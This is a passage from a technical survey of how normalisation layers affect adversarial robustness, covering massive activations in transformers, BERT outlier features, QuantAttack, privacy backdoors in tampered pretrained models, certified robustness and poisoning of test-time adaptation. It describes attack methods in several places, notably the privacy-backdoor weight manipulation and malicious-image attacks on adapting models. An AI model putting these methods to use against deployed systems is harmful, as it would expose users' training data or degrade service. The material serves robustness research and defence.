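If the divisor were a scaled MAD, it would stay at about 1, since one value in 768 barely changes it, and the other features would keep their proper size. But the large feature would come out at about 100 instead of 26.7, and the output vector would be 3.7 times as long as with layer normalisation. If an attention layer compared two such tokens, their score would be about 14 times as large. The limit of $\sqrt{d-1}$ on each output would no longer apply.

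This is a problem if the network needs the large feature. A robust scale treats that feature as contamination, but a network trained with layer normalisation has learned to work with the divisor the feature produces. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) argues that very large activations, through their interaction with normalisation, serve as implicit parameters, which are fixed quantities stored in the network's activations instead of its weights. The table above suggests how this could work. With one feature at 1,000, the others keep only 3% of their contrast, so the layer's output is nearly the same vector whatever else the token contains. With a MAD, the other features would vary at full size again, and the output would no longer be nearly constant.

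### Natural outliers in transformers

Transformers can have unusually large features even without an attack. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for them in the learned scale and shift of each layer's final normalisation. They counted a feature as an outlier if its scale and shift were both at least three standard deviations from their averages in at least half of the layers, but relaxed this rule for two of the models. BERT-base, a language model with 768 features per token, had two outliers. In a brief test on Wikipedia text, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in the outlier features.

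The researchers then set the learned scale and shift of these features to zero in every layer and measured how well each model filled in hidden words. The table gives the cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions.

| Model | Parameters set to zero | Unaltered model | Random features removed | Outlier features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
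| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

(The paper's text attributes a nearly fourfold rise in RoBERTa's loss to 24 parameters. According to its table, 24 parameters raise the loss to 5.23, and the fourfold rise takes 48.)

BERT-base also did much worse on other language tasks when both outlier features were removed after training. Its score for judging how similar two sentences are fell from 88.8 to 44.7, while removing random pairs of features changed no task's average score by more than 1.1 points. But when Kovaleva and colleagues removed the outlier features before training the model on each task, no score fell by more than 2.9 points, so the model can largely do without them if it is trained further.

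The experiment does not isolate the effect of the normalisation statistics, because removing a large feature takes away any information it carries and also lowers the standard deviation at the next normalisation, which enlarges all the other features. A researcher could separate these two effects by hiding the feature from later layers but still counting it when computing the mean and variance. The experiment also requires access to the model's weights, so it is not an attack through the input.

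#### Very large activations

Later work focuses on massive activations, which are hidden values far larger than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and Van Schijndel (2021) with first identifying extreme feature dimensions in GPT-2, and cites Sun and colleagues (2024) among the more recent reports of massive activations. The paper traces these activations to the weights of the root-mean-square normalisation and the feed-forward part of one layer, and finds that the affected token's properties vary little across inputs.

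Researchers disagree about whether these activations serve a purpose. The activations often occur with attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever their content. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* proposes that sinks concentrate gradients on a few tokens during training, and that a massive activation counteracts this because normalisation then shrinks the gradient. The theorem about amplification proves that this effect is possible, but not that it is why the activations appear.

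*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tests the connection by changing the architecture. Two changes removed the massive activations but left the attention sinks in place. One added further normalisation around each block. The other replaced normalisation with DynamicTanh, a fixed S-shaped function applied to each feature separately, so a large feature cannot change a shared divisor. The paper reports no measurable loss in language modelling from suppressing either phenomenon alone. A network trained from the start with a robust scale might therefore work without massive activations, even though switching an already trained network to a robust scale could harm it. The experiments measured activations and language modelling but did not test resistance to an attacker.

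#### Telling natural outliers from adversarial ones

An operator can't tell from size alone that a large feature is malicious. Natural outliers tend to occupy the same positions for most inputs, and the network has learned to use them. The operator could record their usual positions and sizes and look for deviations from them, but an attacker could exploit the natural outliers too.

Suppose one of 768 features is naturally at 100, so the divisor is 3.74. Doubling that feature to 200 raises the divisor to 7.28 and nearly halves the other features. Adding a second feature of 100 instead raises the divisor only to 5.19. Suppressing the natural outlier makes the other features 3.7 times as large, which may also cause errors. Any of these changes may be hard to produce from the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports a consistency which suggests that massive activations change very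 little across ordinary inputs, but ordinary inputs are not designed to change them.

### Attacks that involve the statistics directly

*QuantAttack* (2023) appears to be the published attack that comes closest to targeting layer-normalisation statistics. It aims to make a vision transformer run slowly and use more computing resources, rather than to make its output wrong. The transformer saves time by doing most of its multiplications with low-precision numbers, and switches to higher precision for features above a threshold. The attacker alters an image to push as many features as possible over that threshold.

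The attack produced such outliers in the feed-forward parts of the network but not in the attention parts. This matched a difference in the learned scale $\gamma$ of the normalisation layer before each part. Before the feed-forward parts, $\gamma$ was below 1 in the first nine blocks and rose gradually, but before the attention parts it stayed low in every block. The paper also describes an attempt to lower the mean and variance of the whole input, and concludes that $\gamma$ mattered most.

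The bound on layer normalisation helps to explain both results. Ignoring the learned shift, no output can exceed $\gamma\sqrt{d-1}$. With 768 features and a threshold of 6, for example, a feature with $\gamma$ below about 0.22 could never cross the threshold. Lowering the variance of the whole input achieves little, because the layer divides by the smaller standard deviation and the squares of the normalised values still add up to $d$. The attacker has to concentrate the token's variance in a few features. However, the evidence about $\gamma$ comes from comparing attention and feed-forward layers in trained networks, and these layers also differ in other ways. A stronger test would change $\gamma$ and repeat the attack.

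An attacker who supplies the model has much more control. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes pretrained models that have been tampered with to capture the data used to fine-tune them. Layer normalisation hinders this attack because its rescaling depends on the input and can weaken the gradients that carry the stolen data. The attacker therefore splits the feature vector into two parts and sets the weights so that normalisation treats the parts almost independently. The layer then behaves almost like a fixed multiplication and addition.

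A large constant feature has a similar effect. With one of 768 features fixed at 1,000, doubling the variance of the others raises the standard deviation by only 0.04%, compared with 41% without the constant feature. The divisor is then nearly constant, and the attacker can choose a learned scale that cancels it. A few features can therefore dominate the statistics, but the attacker achieves this by altering the model rather than by sending a malicious input.

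#### Certified robustness without the division

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) examines how much robustness a mathematical procedure can guarantee. The procedure assumes an attacker can change the numbers representing a word by a limited amount. It tracks the possible range of every feature through the network and certifies a prediction if no combination of values within those ranges could change it.

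Layer normalisation makes these ranges much wider. To limit the output, the procedure needs a lower bound on the standard deviation. If a feature's difference from the mean could be anywhere between −0.5 and 2, the lower bound on its square is zero. When this happens for many features at once, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small and the calculated output range becomes very wide, even if no real input could bring all the features to the mean together.

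The paper compared standard layer normalisation with a version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and with no normalisation. The guarantees were significantly tighter for both alternatives. Removing only the division had little effect on ordinary accuracy, which was slightly lower on Yelp reviews and slightly higher on film reviews. A weak guarantee may mean that the network is fragile, or only that the procedure overestimates what an attacker can do, so these results do not prove that the division makes a transformer easier to attack.

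### Adapting models without batch normalisation

Normalising each input separately does not isolate users if the network updates its weights on their inputs. Suppose the network takes one gradient step on a batch of $n$ images:

$$\theta'=\theta-\frac{s}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{adapt}}(x_k;\theta),$$

where $s$ is the step size and $\ell_{\text{adapt}}$ is the loss that the adaptation method tries to lower. The loss on a benign target depends on a malicious image $x_i$ only through $\theta'$, so its gradient is

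$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}_t}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{s}{n}\left(\frac{\partial^2\ell_{\text{adapt}}(x_i;\theta)}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}\,\text{loss}_t.$$

The gradient through the update step shrinks as the batch grows, like the gradient through a batch mean, but it also shrinks as the step size decreases. Without batch normalisation it is the attacker's only gradient, and Wu and colleagues note that their usual shortcut of ignoring the update step does not work in that case.

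They tested this route with a much simpler attack on test-time training, the rotation-prediction method that Cong and colleagues also attacked. The network was a ResNet with group normalisation. The attacker rotated some images by 180 degrees before submitting them, to confuse the rotation task and so cause misguided updates. The attack required no gradients, labels or knowledge of the weights. The table compares the resulting rise in benign error with the rise from the optimised indiscriminate attack on batch statistics.

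| Malicious images in 200 | Error with group normalisation, before / after | Rise through weight updates | Rise through batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.48% / 18.84% | 4.4 points | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 14.50% / 21.03% | 6.5 points | 9.4 points |
| 40 | 14.50% / 25.39% | 10.9 points | 17.3 points |

(Wu and colleagues' text gives the dataset for the rotation attack as CIFAR-10-C, while the caption of their results table says ImageNet-C. The low error without an attack fits CIFAR-10-C much better.)

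With ten malicious images, the crude attack through the weights did almost as much damage as the optimised attack through the statistics. The two experiments used different networks and adaptation methods, so we can't tell from them which attack is more dangerous in general. The results do show that a network can still be seriously vulnerable after group normalisation replaces batch normalisation. The rotation figures may understate this vulnerability, since Cong and colleagues' optimised images cut the accuracy of a group-normalised network by 34 points.

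The two routes also need different precautions. Batch statistics affect only the current batch unless the operator averages them over time, but a change to the weights lasts until a reset or later updates undo it. Using group normalisation and keeping the weights fixed removes both routes.

Wu and colleagues point out that methods that adapt to a single image also avoid the risk, because each prediction is independent, but that they usually perform worse than methods that use a whole batch. They avoid the risk only if they discard the changes before the next image arrives, which DUA does not do.
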